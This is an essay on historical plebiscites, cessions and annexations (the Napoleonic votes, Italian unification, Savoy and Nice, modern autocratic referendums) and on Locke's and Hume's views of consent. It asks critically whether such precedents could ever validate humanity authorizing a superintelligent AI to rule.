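# Historical transfers of sovereignty by popular consent as precedents for authorizing AI rule

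## What it means to transfer sovereignty by consent

Sovereignty is the right to make final political decisions for a territory and its people. Many peoples, or bodies acting for them, have agreed to hand some or all of that right to someone else. Some did it by referendum, a popular vote on an issue, organized by a state or a body acting as one. Older writers call such a vote a plebiscite when it concerns a ruler or the state a territory belongs to. In other cases a parliament voted to join an existing state on that state's terms (accession), or a ruler signed the territory over by treaty or deed (cession). Some of these decisions were made under the watch of soldiers, and others were about as free as political decisions can be. The cases bear on whether people could authorize an artificial intelligence to rule them, and whether any past transfer could serve as a model.

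### Full, partial and pooled sovereignty

Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, writing in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, thought sovereignty was absolute, so whoever held it held all of it, over every matter in the territory. Many theorists have since abandoned that view. The political scientist Robert Keohane treats sovereignty as a variable, so that one authority can be supreme over trade and have no say over defence. In *Contested Sovereignty*, a catalogue of 602 referendums on sovereignty, Mendez and Germann (2018) build on Keohane and distinguish three kinds.

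Independent states have full sovereignty, at least ideally. Other states recognise them, nobody inside the territory outranks them, and outsiders have no right to interfere. In 1791 revolutionary France held a vote on annexation in Avignon and the neighbouring Comtat Venaissin, and full sovereignty over both passed from the Papal States to France. Mendez and Germann class Avignon as a territory that France had conquered militarily, which suggests a problem with many such votes. A region inside a state, such as the Basque Country in Spain, can have partial sovereignty. The national government keeps its international standing but gives up some of its supremacy at home. States pool sovereignty when they exercise power in some fields through a common body. Members of the European Union remain recognised states, but the Union has final authority over their trade policy.

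Transfers of sovereignty differ in what people consent to, as well as in how much power moves. People may accept a new person or body to govern the same state, as French voters did when they approved Napoleon. They may accept a new state, as Avignon did, or shared authority over some matters, as countries do when they join the European Union. Mendez and Germann count only votes that shift power between at least two territorial centres. They therefore exclude South Africa's 1992 referendum on ending white-only rule, which changed who held power without moving it from one territory to another. Their definition also excludes votes to give one man power over a country, and would exclude a vote to give an AI that power.

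An AI with general powers would be a new ruler, while one that decided only monetary policy, for example, would look more like a shared authority. The difference affects how strong a precedent is, because a well-run vote on sharing trade policy is weak evidence that any people has freely accepted a new ruler.

### AI rule and the argument from precedent

AI rule here means an arrangement in which an AI makes final and binding political decisions, rather than advising people who make them. People usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Governments already use much weaker systems to allocate welfare and to inform decisions about detention before trial. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) calls this governing, meaning settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine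 how an institution functions. In these uses, though, the AI is a tool that some people use to exercise power over others. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff 2025) likewise treats present systems as "structural mediators" of political power. It leaves to later work the idea of an AI as an actor in the social contract, which is the role an AI would have under AI rule.

Consent matters here because governing well does not seem to be enough. Lazar argues that even if those who govern through AI used their power only for justified aims, there would still be cause for concern. The power of some over others is presumptively in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-determination, so it needs proper authority as well as good aims. Consent is among the oldest accounts of where such authority comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007)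 finds a forerunner in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates argues that long residence in Athens commits him to obeying its laws. If people freely agreed to AI rule, the complaint that it robbed them of self-government would be much weaker, because they would have used their self-government to choose it. This gives supporters of AI rule a reason to want consent and its critics a reason to ask whether that consent could ever be real.

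History comes in through an argument from precedent:

1. Peoples have validly consented to give up self-government.
2. It is possible to state what made that consent valid.
3. A transfer of power to a superintelligent ruler could meet the same conditions.

Therefore humanity could validly authorize such a ruler.

The conclusion does not imply that humanity should do so. The first premise is also easier to defend than it looks, because a single sound case makes it true, however many other plebiscites were rigged. But "self-government" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the only sound cases are ones in which states pooled a few powers and kept the rest, the first premise is true only in a sense too weak to support the conclusion. The risk with the second premise is that a list of conditions drawn from transfers between human beings may omit one that nobody thought to write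 down because every human ruler met it.

The first premise is tested in the sections on the Napoleonic plebiscites, votes held after a territory had already been taken, the supervised plebiscites that followed the First World War, decolonisation, parliaments that gave up a state, colonial treaties, and Fiji and Newfoundland. A later section measures how often sovereignty votes were free. The same cases also test the second premise, because each shows what consent looks like with some condition missing. The sections on European treaties after a rejection and on taking sovereignty back test it too, by examining what effect a No had and whether a Yes was final. The third premise is covered in the sections on what earlier recipients of power had that a superintelligent ruler would lack, and on whether all of humanity could be asked.

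### Nine tests of consent

The historical sections judge each transfer by nine conditions:

- Honest count: voters cast their ballots without exposure to reprisal, and officials report the votes as cast.
- Open outcome: nobody has already settled the matter on the ground before the people give their answer.
- Freedom from force: no army, police or party can punish a No.
- Open choice: nobody has picked the options or the list of voters so as to yield one result.
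- Mandate: those who consent on behalf of others had authority to decide this question.
- Shared terms: both sides understand the agreement to mean the same thing.
- Tolerable alternative: refusing would leave people in a condition they could bear.
- Effective refusal: a No stops the transfer.
- Revocability: those who gave consent, or their successors, can later take the power back.

This list of tests is provisional. Some of the tests overlap, a transfer can partly pass a test, and philosophers would dispute whether all of them are necessary. They draw on philosophical accounts of valid consent, the disagreement between John Locke and David Hume over whether government rests on consent at all, and the official standards for referendums.

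### Voluntary, informed, and given by someone entitled to give it

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund reports a common view that nobody is under another person's authority without having consented, and that consent is null unless it meets conditions such as being uncoerced and informed. According to Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019), consent theorists generally require that the act be voluntary, that the person know it amounts to consent and roughly to what, and that the person intend to consent.

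Puryear accepts the first condition, loosens the second, knowledge, and rejects the third, intention. Puryear read a sign at a port terminal in Barbados saying that anyone who entered consented to inspection, and walked in meaning only to reach the town. Puryear argues that this was still consent, and that it is enough if a person could reasonably have been expected to know what they were consenting to. In a referendum, intention is seldom a problem because everybody understands what a ballot is for, but knowledge is a problem, and the looser standard does not remove it. A chief who marked a treaty after hearing a bad translation was ignorant without being at fault, and the test of shared terms exists for such cases.

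What makes an act voluntary is harder to define. *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation*, an article from the political science students' association IAPSS, quotes conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons proposed in 1976 for treating silence as consent. Among them, the means of dissenting must be reasonably easy to use, and dissent must not have extremely detrimental consequences for the dissenter. These conditions suggest asking whether anyone could punish a No vote and whether life after one would be bearable.

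Estlund's theory of consent would sometimes override effective refusal, which looks like the least controversial of the nine tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most theorists consider consent void when it would be wrong to give it, as with consent to slavery. Estlund argues that, by symmetry, a refusal is void when it would be wrong to refuse. An advocate of AI rule could argue on this basis that if only a superintelligence could prevent some catastrophe, humanity might have no right to refuse its rule. Critics doubt that the result is still consent, since it depends so little on a person's own will. This doubt is decisive for the argument from precedent, which rests on what peoples actually agreed to.

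### Locke and Hume

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody comes under another's political power without consenting. Each individual must consent to form the community, but after that the majority binds every member, because illness, business and conflicting interests make unanimity on every later question nearly impossible. A majority vote therefore presupposes a group whose members have already agreed to abide by majorities. An existing state can claim to be such a group more plausibly than humanity as a whole can.

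Locke also separates express consent, a positive promise, from tacit consent, which a person gives by owning land in a country or merely travelling on its roads. Tacit consent obliges people to obey only while they stay or keep the land. Express consent makes them members for good, unless the government dissolves or a public act releases them. The test of revocability is therefore stricter than Locke's account of express consent. But Locke supports the test for later generations, writing that no one can by any compact bind "his children or posterity".

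The test of mandate is Locke's almost word for word. His *Second Treatise* argues that a legislature holds a delegated power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so only the people can transfer the power to make laws. The Ionian Islands followed this principle in 1863, when, as Mendez and Germann note, the islanders elected delegates to an assembly whose task was to decide on union with Greece.

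Locke also limits what people can consent to. He argues that nobody can transfer more power than they have, and nobody has arbitrary power even over their own life, so nobody can give such power to a ruler. On this view, even a flawless vote for an AI that ruled by decree, with no standing laws and no judge to whom its subjects could appeal, would be void. The objection might not apply to an AI bound by law. The nine tests do not address it directly, because they mostly concern how people consent.

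Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), agrees with Locke that the first chieftains must have ruled by consent, since no man was strong enough to subdue a multitude by himself. But he argues that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest, "without any pretence of a fair consent". Even in the English Revolution of 1688, the favourite example of Locke's party, a majority of some seven hundred men changed the succession for nearly ten million people. Hume does not doubt that most of those people were content with the change, but he questions whether they were given a choice, since the new government punished whoever refused to submit. In the few cases where consent does seem to have played a part, he finds it so irregular, limited, or mixed with fraud or violence that it carries little authority. Several of the nine tests restate this objection as questions.

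Hume calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but objects that it hardly ever does, and that people's wishes count for least when a new government is being set up. This objection rests on the historical record, which has grown since he wrote. The earliest modern sovereignty referendum that Mendez and Germann found, a Massachusetts vote on declaring independence, took place in 1776, twenty-eight years after his essay. Locke had denied that history could settle the matter, remarking that an argument from what has been to what ought to be "has no great force". His remark also counts against the argument from precedent, because showing that peoples have transferred sovereignty by consent does not show that they were entitled to do so. The argument therefore needs its second premise.

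Hume is scathing about tacit consent. He argues that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day does not consent to a government by staying in the country, any more than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. This is the classic statement of the view that consent requires a tolerable alternative. Yet Hume also supplies the best argument against applying that requirement strictly. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740; see Pomona College 2024), he says that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee must pay it, while a man who promises money to a robber need not, though their situations differ little. Hume attributes the difference to public interest and convenience. A people that gives up its independence to escape ruin may likewise have bound itself, especially if the new ruler did not help cause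 the danger.

If consent is so rare, something else must explain why anyone owes obedience. Hume points to long possession, which gets subjects used to a dynasty that began as usurpers, and to the usefulness of settled government. A defender of AI rule could similarly argue that a good enough ruler needs no vote, but precedents of consent would not support that argument.

### The Venice Commission's code

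The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) is the most practical of the sources. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote it. The code requires the authorities to stay neutral and forbids them to spend public money on campaigning. The question must be clear and not suggest an answer, and an impartial body must check it beforehand. Voting is secret, observers may watch the count, and an appeal body can annul the result if irregularities may have affected it. If the ballot offers several options, one of them should be the status quo. The tests of an honest count and an open choice are based on these rules.

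Two other rules cover what happens after the vote. If voters reject a text in a binding referendum, the authorities may not adopt it without another referendum for a certain period. Rhode Island shows why this rule is useful. Its voters rejected the United States constitution in 1788, and, according to Mendez and Germann, the state later joined by a route that bypassed a popular vote. The second rule is that when an authority other than parliament has called the referendum, parliament or the voters should be able to revise the result later, after a reasonable interval where one applies. The drafters were thinking of laws and constitutions, which a state can amend, so this second rule applies only loosely to a state that has voted to dissolve itself.

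The Council of Europe code also presupposes a country with working courts, an electoral commission and a settled body of voters. Misuse of referendums within countries prompted its revision. In October 2016 the Venice Commission warned against using referendums to bypass constitutional safeguards such as a qualified majority in parliament, and observed that most of the referendums that then concerned it aimed to concentrate power and reduce parliament's control.

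## The Napoleonic plebiscites and popular approval of one man's rule

Rulers used referendums to concentrate power long before the Venice Commission warned against the practice. Napoleon Bonaparte asked French voters to approve his rule four times between 1800 and 1815. His nephew Louis-Napoleon, later Emperor Napoleon III, did the same three times between 1851 and 1870. These votes are the closest historical equivalent of a people authorizing an AI to rule them, because they put a single ruler in charge of the whole government.

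The table gives the official results, with round figures for 1802, 1804 and 1815.

| Year | What voters approved | How they voted | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Constitution naming Napoleon First Consul | Signed register | 3,011,007 | 1,562 | 99.9% |
| 1802 | Consulate for life | Signed register | 3,650,000 | 8,300 | 99.8% |
| 1804 | Hereditary imperial title | Signed register | 3,500,000 | 2,600 | 99.9% |
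| 1815 | Additional Act to the constitution | Signed register | 1,500,000 | 5,700 | 99.6% |
| 1851 | Louis-Napoleon's authority, and power to write a constitution | Paper ballot | 7,481,231 | 647,292 | 92.0% |
| 1852 | Hereditary empire | Paper ballot | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | 96.9% |
| 1870 | Liberal reforms of the empire | Paper ballot | 7,358,786 | 1,571,939 | 82.4% |

### Signed registers, 1800 to 1815

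Napoleon took power first and held the vote afterwards. In the coup of November 1799, his troops drove the deputies of the lower chamber out of their hall. They then rounded up some of the deputies, who approved a provisional government of three consuls. In December, a new constitution named Napoleon First Consul for ten years, and the government submitted it to the voters. The historian Malcolm Crook writes in *The Resistible Rise of Napoleon Bonaparte* that the public met the coup with apathy and waited to see who would win.

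Men voted by signing a register, which lay open for several days at the town hall, the notary's office or the local court, so the government had the name of anyone who voted No. Officially, no more than about 8,300 men did so in any of the four votes, out of an electorate of several million. The signed registers therefore could not produce an honest count, and in 1800 the government also falsified the total.

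Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, announced 3,011,007 Yes votes and 1,562 No votes in the 1800 plebiscite. According to Wikipedia's *1800 French constitutional referendum*, that implied a turnout of about 46 percent, but only about 1,550,000 men had voted Yes. Lucien had nearly doubled the total, and the corrected turnout was about 24 percent. The historian Claude Langlois exposed the fraud from the archives in 1972.

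He added the votes to hide the fact that three voters in four had stayed away. Yes would have won without them, since almost all the genuine votes were in favour. Crook grants that midwinter in an economic crisis was a bad time to hold a vote, but still takes the low turnout as a sign that most Frenchmen were reserving judgement. Langlois, who corrected the total more than 170 years later, calls the episode "the coup d'état of 18 Pluviôse" in his title. That was the date of the announcement in the revolutionary calendar, according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *On 18 Pluvôise Year VIII, results of the plebiscite are published*. The Venice Commission's code now provides for independent observers at the count, who might have caught the fraud at once.

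Support was broader in 1802, after Napoleon had made peace with Britain and come to terms with the Catholic Church. The Senate granted him the consulate for life, with the right to name a successor. Nearly half of all registered voters said Yes, which Crook sees as much more solid support. He adds, though, that they had little alternative but to recognise what he calls the "latest coup d'état". In 1804 the Senate made Napoleon emperor, and the government asked voters only about making the title hereditary. Voters had now accepted his rule for ten years, then for life, and then the rule of his heirs. Each Yes left fewer occasions when the government would have to ask them again, and in 1804 they also claimed to bind their descendants, which Locke thought nobody could do.

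The 1815 vote, held after Napoleon returned from exile on Elba, was formally on the Additional Act, a set of constitutional changes, but it was also a vote on his return to power. Only about one and a half million men voted Yes, roughly a fifth of the electorate. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites* maps the areas where more than 80 percent of voters stayed away, and finds the least enthusiasm in the west, a region with a long history of royalist counter-revolution. Staying home was a safer way to refuse than signing No, so turnout in these votes indicates consent better than the Yes share does, although it cannot separate opponents from people who did not care. The government announced its victory on 1 June. Napoleon lost at Waterloo on 18 June and abdicated four days later.

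### Paper ballots, 1851 and 1852

Louis-Napoleon won the presidency of the Second Republic in December 1848. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and on 2 December 1851 he dissolved the National Assembly by force. In a plebiscite on 20 and 21 December, voters said Yes or No to keeping him in authority and letting him write a new constitution based on five principles he had set out in a proclamation on the day of the coup. They voted before the constitution was written.

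Louis-Napoleon had meant to use registers again. Advisers, among them the prefect of police, warned that such obvious pressure would make a disastrous impression, and on 4 December he switched to paper ballots. The No vote was nearly eighty times as large as the highest figure under his uncle. Greater secrecy probably explains part of the increase, but not all of it, because the armed forces had already voted by register and still voted No at a higher rate than the country as a whole. About 11 percent of the army and 24 percent of the navy voted No. The government then burned the military registers, saying that Louis-Napoleon did not wish to know who had opposed him.

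Deliberate fraud seems to have been rare in 1851, and most of the pressure came before the count. A third of the country was under martial law, and most opposition newspapers had disappeared. Officials handed out printed Yes ballots, but No ballots were scarce, which made it hard to vote No for anyone who could not write his own ballot. Polling stations had no voting booths.

The 1852 result, which restored the hereditary empire, is harder to trust. In Toulouse the No vote fell from 6,000 to 1,241 within a year, while the number of registered voters fell by nearly 4,000. Officials had some innocent reasons to remove names from the lists, which they had compiled hastily in 1851 and which still included dead people. But such large and sudden swings are suspicious in towns that had embarrassed the government a year earlier.

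### How much of the support was real

Victor Hugo, in his pamphlet *Napoléon le Petit*, accused Louis-Napoleon of stealing every man's vote. The novelist George Sand disagreed. In a May 1852 letter to the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini, she granted that there had been excessive terror and slander, but thought the people would have voted the same way without them. Many later historians side with her, including Pierre Lévêque, who writes of a deep and instinctive approval by the majority of the French.

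There is good evidence that Louis-Napoleon's popular support was real. He had already won a contested election in 1848, three years before his coup. In the eastern department of Moselle, according to Lentz's *Le plébiscite du 8 mai 1870 en Moselle*, he took 76 percent of that vote against some 20 percent for General Cavaignac. Martial law also seems to have made little difference to the 1851 plebiscite. Net support, measured as Yes votes minus No votes as a share of registered voters, was 68 percent in departments that were under martial law but had not risen against the coup, and 69 percent in departments with neither martial law nor a rising.

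That comparison cannot rule out pressure that was the same everywhere, such as the shortage of No ballots. Some local results also look wrong. The district of Béziers, in the south, rose against the coup and then gave it more support than the surrounding department did. Still, Louis-Napoleon would probably have won an honest vote in 1851. But winning might not have authorized him, because he had already dissolved the Assembly and he commanded the army, so voters had no assurance that a No would restore the constitution he had broken. Hume's complaint about 1688, that people were content but had no choice, also applies to France in 1851.

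### The triumph of 1870

By the late 1860s the opposition was gaining ground at each parliamentary election, and Napoleon III had conceded reforms that made ministers answerable to parliament. In April 1870 he asked voters to approve the liberal reforms made since 1860. A vote for the reforms was also a vote for the Empire, so republicans campaigned against them even though they brought France closer to what republicans wanted. Lentz points out that some of the most reactionary voters approved the reforms.

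The 1870 plebiscite came closest of the seven votes to an honest count. The ballot was secret, voting lasted a single day and officials counted in public. The campaign was much less fair. Lentz found that the administration sent every voter the emperor's appeal for a Yes and distributed nothing for the other side. The interior ministry suggested to the prefect of Moselle that he spread a rumour of a conspiracy against Napoleon III. But opponents held meetings and printed leaflets, and Lentz found no physical coercion. About 83 percent of registered voters took part, and 82 percent of valid votes were Yes. Lentz considers rural France's attachment to the dynasty real, though sometimes naive, and the historian Stephen Lee calls the result "a massive vote of confidence".

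The London weekly The Spectator judged at the time that the vote had been fair. Its *News of the Week* for 14 May 1870 noted, however, that the large cities had voted No, as had perhaps 50,000 of 300,000 soldiers. It concluded that France in general disapproved of revolution, "but as Paris makes revolutions, and not France in general", the vote settled nothing for good.

The Empire lasted less than four more months. As *La guerre de 70 et la chute du Second Empire* recounts, Napoleon III declared war on Prussia on 19 July, partly because he hoped a victory would strengthen his regime. The Prussians captured him at Sedan on 2 September, and republicans in Paris proclaimed a republic two days later.

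The Yes votes of May 1870 may have been sincere, despite Napoleon III's fall later that year. Millions of people had approved a ruler at peace, who then went to war without asking them and lost an army. The weakness was in treating a single vote as permission for whatever he did next. Voters who changed their minds could not call another plebiscite, so consent was withdrawn through a revolution in one city, without a vote. Regular parliamentary elections, which offered a choice of candidates, had revealed the growing discontent that the plebiscite concealed. People who voted once for AI rule would be in a worse position than the French of 1870, because they would have less idea what their ruler might do next.

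### Why a ruler who already holds power asks for a vote

The Bonapartes controlled the army and the administration before they held their plebiscites, as did most rulers who have copied them. Alberto Penadés and Sergio Velasco (2023) argue in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* that a plebiscite still helps a dictator by protecting him against both ordinary opponents and rivals inside the regime.

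Protesting alone is dangerous, so a ruler's opponents need to know that many others share their view and would come out too. A 95 percent Yes vote hides how many opponents there are, even if nobody quite believes the number. It also means that any neighbour could be a supporter, or willing to pose as one, so talking politics becomes risky and people keep their opinions to themselves. Chile's underground opposition understood this in 1978. When General Pinochet held a "national consultation" on his rule, the opposition's leaflets urged people not to say Yes when they meant No.

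Rivals inside the regime learn instead that the ruler controls the state, because he can get officials all over the country to deliver an enormous Yes. A plot then looks less promising. He also picks the question, and can use it to divide his rivals. In Spain, General Franco asked voters to approve a monarchy with a king as his eventual successor, which made royalist officers more willing to accept his own continued rule. If this account is right, it explains why Lucien Bonaparte invented almost a million and a half votes that he did not need. A turnout of 24 percent would have shown opponents how few people had rallied to his brother.

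Penadés and Velasco tested the idea on authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008, over 41 percent of which held at least one referendum. They controlled for wealth, growth, natural resources, type of regime and other elections. In one model, a surviving regime's risk of collapse in any given year was over 27 percent lower if it had held a plebiscite. In another, regimes that held a plebiscite lasted over 46 percent longer. These figures are for regimes, which can outlive a ruler. Egypt under Nasser and Sadat, for example, counts as one regime. The risk of a coup stayed low for about ten years after a plebiscite, and then the effect disappeared. The effect on mass protest was weaker and depended on which other elections the model included.

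These estimates may overstate how much plebiscites prolong a regime. The survival models sort regimes by whether they ever held a plebiscite, and a regime that falls in its second year has had little time to hold one, so some of the extra longevity may come from the sorting. The same researchers found in 2022 that plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life, which reduces the problem without removing it. Secure rulers may also be more willing to hold a vote. Even so, the direction of the result counts against the common hope that a dictator who consults the people is on the way to sharing power with them. Dictators almost never lose plebiscites, though Pinochet lost one in 1988 and Chile returned to democracy.

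Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites*, analysed 162 referendums in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012. Yes votes of 99 percent tended to occur in ethnically divided countries and, to some extent, under personal tyrannies, but generally not in communist states. Penadés and Velasco summarise the explanation as that totalitarian regimes have less need for such results because they already have other ways to control people and make them profess loyalty. On this view, a 99 percent Yes vote is a public act of submission, and a ruler who needs one may be unable to take loyalty for granted.

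A large majority for a ruler already in power may be genuine, but resigned voters can produce the same result as enthusiastic ones. If an AI already ran a country's ministries and police, a 90 percent Yes vote would not show whether people wanted its rule or had given up on stopping it.

### Guinea in 2025

Some leaders still follow a coup with a new constitution and a popular vote. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé won voters' approval for a new constitution that allowed him to seek a third term, but the army still overthrew him in 2021, soon after he was sworn in. General Mamady Doumbouya, who led the coup, became head of a transitional government and promised not to run for president.

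On 21 September 2025 Guineans voted on a constitution proposed by the junta. Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026), in *The World of Referendums*, report that the constitution strengthened the presidency and made later revision very difficult. Opposition groups boycotted the vote, the media worked under severe restrictions, and the referendum and its procedures had no legal basis. The official result was 89 percent Yes. Later that year Doumbouya ran for president after all, and won.

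Military rulers in Mali and Chad entrenched themselves by constitutional referendum in 2023, and Gabon's did so in 2024. Labud and colleagues link these votes to Penadés and Velasco's finding that soldiers are more likely than civilian dictators to call plebiscites. The logic of the theory suggests that this is because an officer who took power in a coup has colleagues who could overthrow him in the same way.

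## Votes held after the territory had already been taken

Napoleon III used plebiscites abroad as well as at home. Between 1860 and 1870 the new Kingdom of Italy absorbed several territories by popular vote, and France gained Savoy and Nice in the same way. In almost every case a revolution, an army or a treaty had settled the matter before anyone voted. Hitler, Stalin and Putin later held votes after the matter was settled too. All these votes do badly on the test of an open outcome, and most do badly on freedom from force. They differ in how many voters wanted the result, but the official figures do little to show this, because a vote on a change most people welcomed and a sham vote under occupation can both produce a Yes of 99 percent.

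### Italy, 1860 to 1870

In 1859 the Kingdom of Sardinia, usually called Piedmont, fought Austria with French help and won Lombardy. Piedmont held no new vote there and relied on one from 1848, when Lombards had signed registers in front of their parish priests during an earlier revolt. Meanwhile the rulers of Tuscany and the neighbouring duchies fled, and provisional governments that favoured Piedmont took over. According to Komáromi (2014), in *Representative Government and Direct Democracy*, literate men in these states elected assemblies, which voted for union. Napoleon III rejected their decision, citing pressure from Piedmont and the warlike conditions. Britain proposed electing new assemblies, but the Piedmontese prime minister, Camillo Cavour, preferred a direct popular vote and looked forward to burying the dukes "beneath the heap of votes". In March 1860 men over 21 in Tuscany and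 Emilia chose between two ballot papers, one for union with Piedmont's constitutional monarchy and one for a separate kingdom.

Two months later Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers. By early September he had taken Naples from Francis II, the Bourbon king of the Two Sicilies, and was ruling as dictator in the name of Piedmont's king, Victor Emmanuel II. The South voted in October. Venetia voted in 1866, when Italy gained it as Prussia's ally in a war against Austria. Rome voted in 1870. The French garrison that protected the pope had left to fight Prussia, and Italian troops had then captured the city.

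| Place | Date of vote | Who held it at the time | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuscany | March 1860 | Provisional government favouring Piedmont | 366,571 | 14,925 |
| Nice (town only) | April 1860 | Piedmont, which had ceded it to France | 6,810 | 11 |
| Savoy | April 1860 | Piedmont, which had ceded it to France | 130,533 | 235 |
| Southern mainland | October 1860 | Garibaldi | 1,302,064 | 10,312 |
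| Sicily | October 1860 | Garibaldi's government | 432,053 | 667 |
| Venetia | October 1866 | Italy | over 640,000 | 69 |
| Rome and its province | October 1870 | Italian army | 133,681 | 1,507 |

These are the official results. The Tuscan figures, for which the No column counts votes for a separate kingdom, come from an inscription in the Historical Marker Database. The figures for the two southern votes come from Osborne's *Former Neapolitan provinces, including Sicily*.

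Tuscany had the fairest ballot of the set. Voters chose between two proposals rather than answering yes or no to one. Nearly 15,000 men chose the losing option, a separate kingdom, though none of them could know who its king would be. Carlo Collodi, who later wrote *Pinocchio*, covered the vote for a Florentine newspaper. In a passage quoted by the Biblioteca liberale, he wrote that a whole people had rarely exercised its sovereign right so calmly.

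Southerners had a narrower choice. They could vote Yes or No to an Italy "one and indivisible" with Victor Emmanuel and his descendants as constitutional kings, so a man who wanted a united republic, or self-government for the South within Italy, could not vote for it. Francesco Crispi, a Sicilian radical in Garibaldi's camp, wanted Sicily and Naples each to elect an assembly as well as hold a plebiscite. According to Denis Mack Smith's *Cavour and Garibaldi 1860* (1985), the assemblies were the radicals' only chance to keep their supremacy in the South a little longer and make Cavour give up some of his more extreme claims. Unlike individual voters, an assembly could have bargained over the terms of joining.

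The southern vote was also public. Each polling station had three urns. The outer two held printed slips, Yes in one and No in the other, and the middle one was empty. The voter took a slip from either outer urn and dropped it into the middle one in view of the officials and the National Guard. Fruci, in *Mitografia e storia dei plebisciti di unificazione nelle Due Sicilie*, reports that some on Garibaldi's side warned the government that timid voters would stay at home and that the enemies of unification would exploit the arrangement. Francis II's foreign minister did complain to the governments of Europe that officials and guards could see who dared to defy them.

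Fruci partly defends the procedure. The state printed both "Yes" and "No" ballots, whereas "No" ballots had been scarce in France in 1851. No European country at the time guaranteed a fully secret ballot, and Britain introduced one only in 1872. The interior minister in Naples ordered provincial governors to protect the expression of every opinion, and rebuked a National Guard captain who had threatened to arrest a councillor if he did not vote. A few men walked into polling stations with a large "No" on their hats, and officials generally let them.

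But the outcome was already settled. On 15 October, six days before the vote, Garibaldi decreed that the Two Sicilies were an integral part of Italy. Two days later the official gazette said this changed nothing, because the plebiscite would go ahead and everything pointed to an immense majority. Fruci thinks this was consistent with how people then understood plebiscites. They saw them as ceremonies that confirmed a change already made, unlike modern referendums, which offer a real choice between two courses.

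In Venetia the vote had more legal weight. Austria handed the province to France, which passed it to Italy, and in the peace treaty of 3 October 1866 Austria recognised the union on condition that the inhabitants consented. The decree, printed in the Giornale di Padova, asked them to declare for or against union with the Kingdom of Italy under Victor Emmanuel and his successors, on a handwritten or printed slip. By then Italian troops and officials were in place, and France completed the handover two days before polling began. Only about one voter in 9,000 voted No. More Venetians probably had doubts but saw little point in recording them. The result is still disputed. *Il plebiscito di annessione del Veneto al Regno d'Italia dell'ottobre 1866* (Trabucco, 2021) quotes a 2012 resolution in which the Veneto regional council accused the Kingdom of Italy of a series of fraudulent acts. Supporters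 of a vote on independence from Italy use the charge as one of their arguments.

The Roman vote took place twelve days after the capture of the city. According to Komáromi, the organisers tried to enlarge the Yes vote by bringing native Romans home free by rail from all over Italy, letting soldiers and under-age boys vote, and issuing voting certificates that a man could use in several districts. The pope forbade Catholics to take part. Because many opponents stayed home on principle and some supporters voted more than once, the Yes share is almost useless as a measure of opinion in Rome.

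### Savoy and Nice

In a secret agreement at Plombières in July 1858, and again in a treaty the following January, Piedmont promised Savoy and Nice, on the French side of the Alps, to Napoleon III in return for his help against Austria. The Savoyards voted on 22 April 1860, nearly two years after the first agreement.

Many people in northern Savoy would have preferred to join Switzerland. Their leaders collected 12,062 signatures from a population that, by their own estimate, included about 30,000 men over 20. They told the British envoy in Berne that more people would have signed if they had not feared displeasing their future rulers. Switzerland was not on the ballot because Piedmont had ceded Savoy to France alone (Thoral 2026, *After Vienna*). Northern voters could choose "Yes", "No" or "Yes and zone", which meant union with France plus a customs-free border with Switzerland. Of 47,474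 votes in the north, 47,076 were for "Yes and zone". In Chamonix, it won 83 of 85 votes, and nobody cast a plain "Yes".

Thoral nevertheless thinks the overall result was genuine. Turnout was almost 97 percent, and any corruption seems to have been marginal. The Piedmontese authorities, who oversaw the vote, were hoping for a No. Newspapers had printed and debated rival petitions for weeks. The Savoyards had also changed the terms before the vote. Napoleon III had been willing to let Switzerland take the north until a delegation went to Paris to protest against any partition, and he offered the free zone to win over the northerners. He also promised to drop the annexation if the vote went against him, though Thoral notes that nobody can know whether he would have kept his word.

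This is a good case for a real majority, but the 235 Noes do not measure the opposition. Fewer than 5,000 registered voters in the whole of Savoy stayed away and only about 70 spoiled their ballots, so if the petition was honest, some 7,000 of the men who had asked to join Switzerland must have voted a few weeks later to join France. French supporters said the petition was dishonest, and that its organisers had collected names in taverns and from children. The more charitable explanation is that the petitioners saw Switzerland was out of reach and accepted the free zone. They chose sensibly between the options left to them after someone else had removed the one they wanted.

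Nice voted a week before Savoy. Osborne's *Inhabitants of Nice voting in a plebiscite* gives a figure of 6,810 to 11, which seems to cover only the town.

### How much of the southern support was real

Historians disagree most about the southern mainland. Roberto Martucci speaks of "forced consent", and admirers of the Bourbons have called the vote a fraud ever since 1860. Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard* (1958) popularized that view. In it, a Sicilian organist votes No and then hears the mayor announce 512 votes for Yes and none against.

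Fruci examined the returns in the Naples archives and found no sign that they had been falsified centrally, as Lucien Bonaparte had falsified those of 1800. A modern recount puts turnout at 1,313,052, or about 80 percent of those eligible, far above the true figure for the 1800 plebiscite. Officials also reported No majorities in 24 communes, including Musellaro in the Abruzzi, where 83 percent voted against and almost everyone took part. At Agerola, near Amalfi, only 26 of 943 registered men voted. People rarely dissented unless their community did, and the city of Naples recorded 104 No votes among more than 100,000 voters. In Fruci's view, patriots and Bourbon loyalists alike expected a community to speak with one voice, so a unanimous vote did not necessarily mean that a town had been intimidated.

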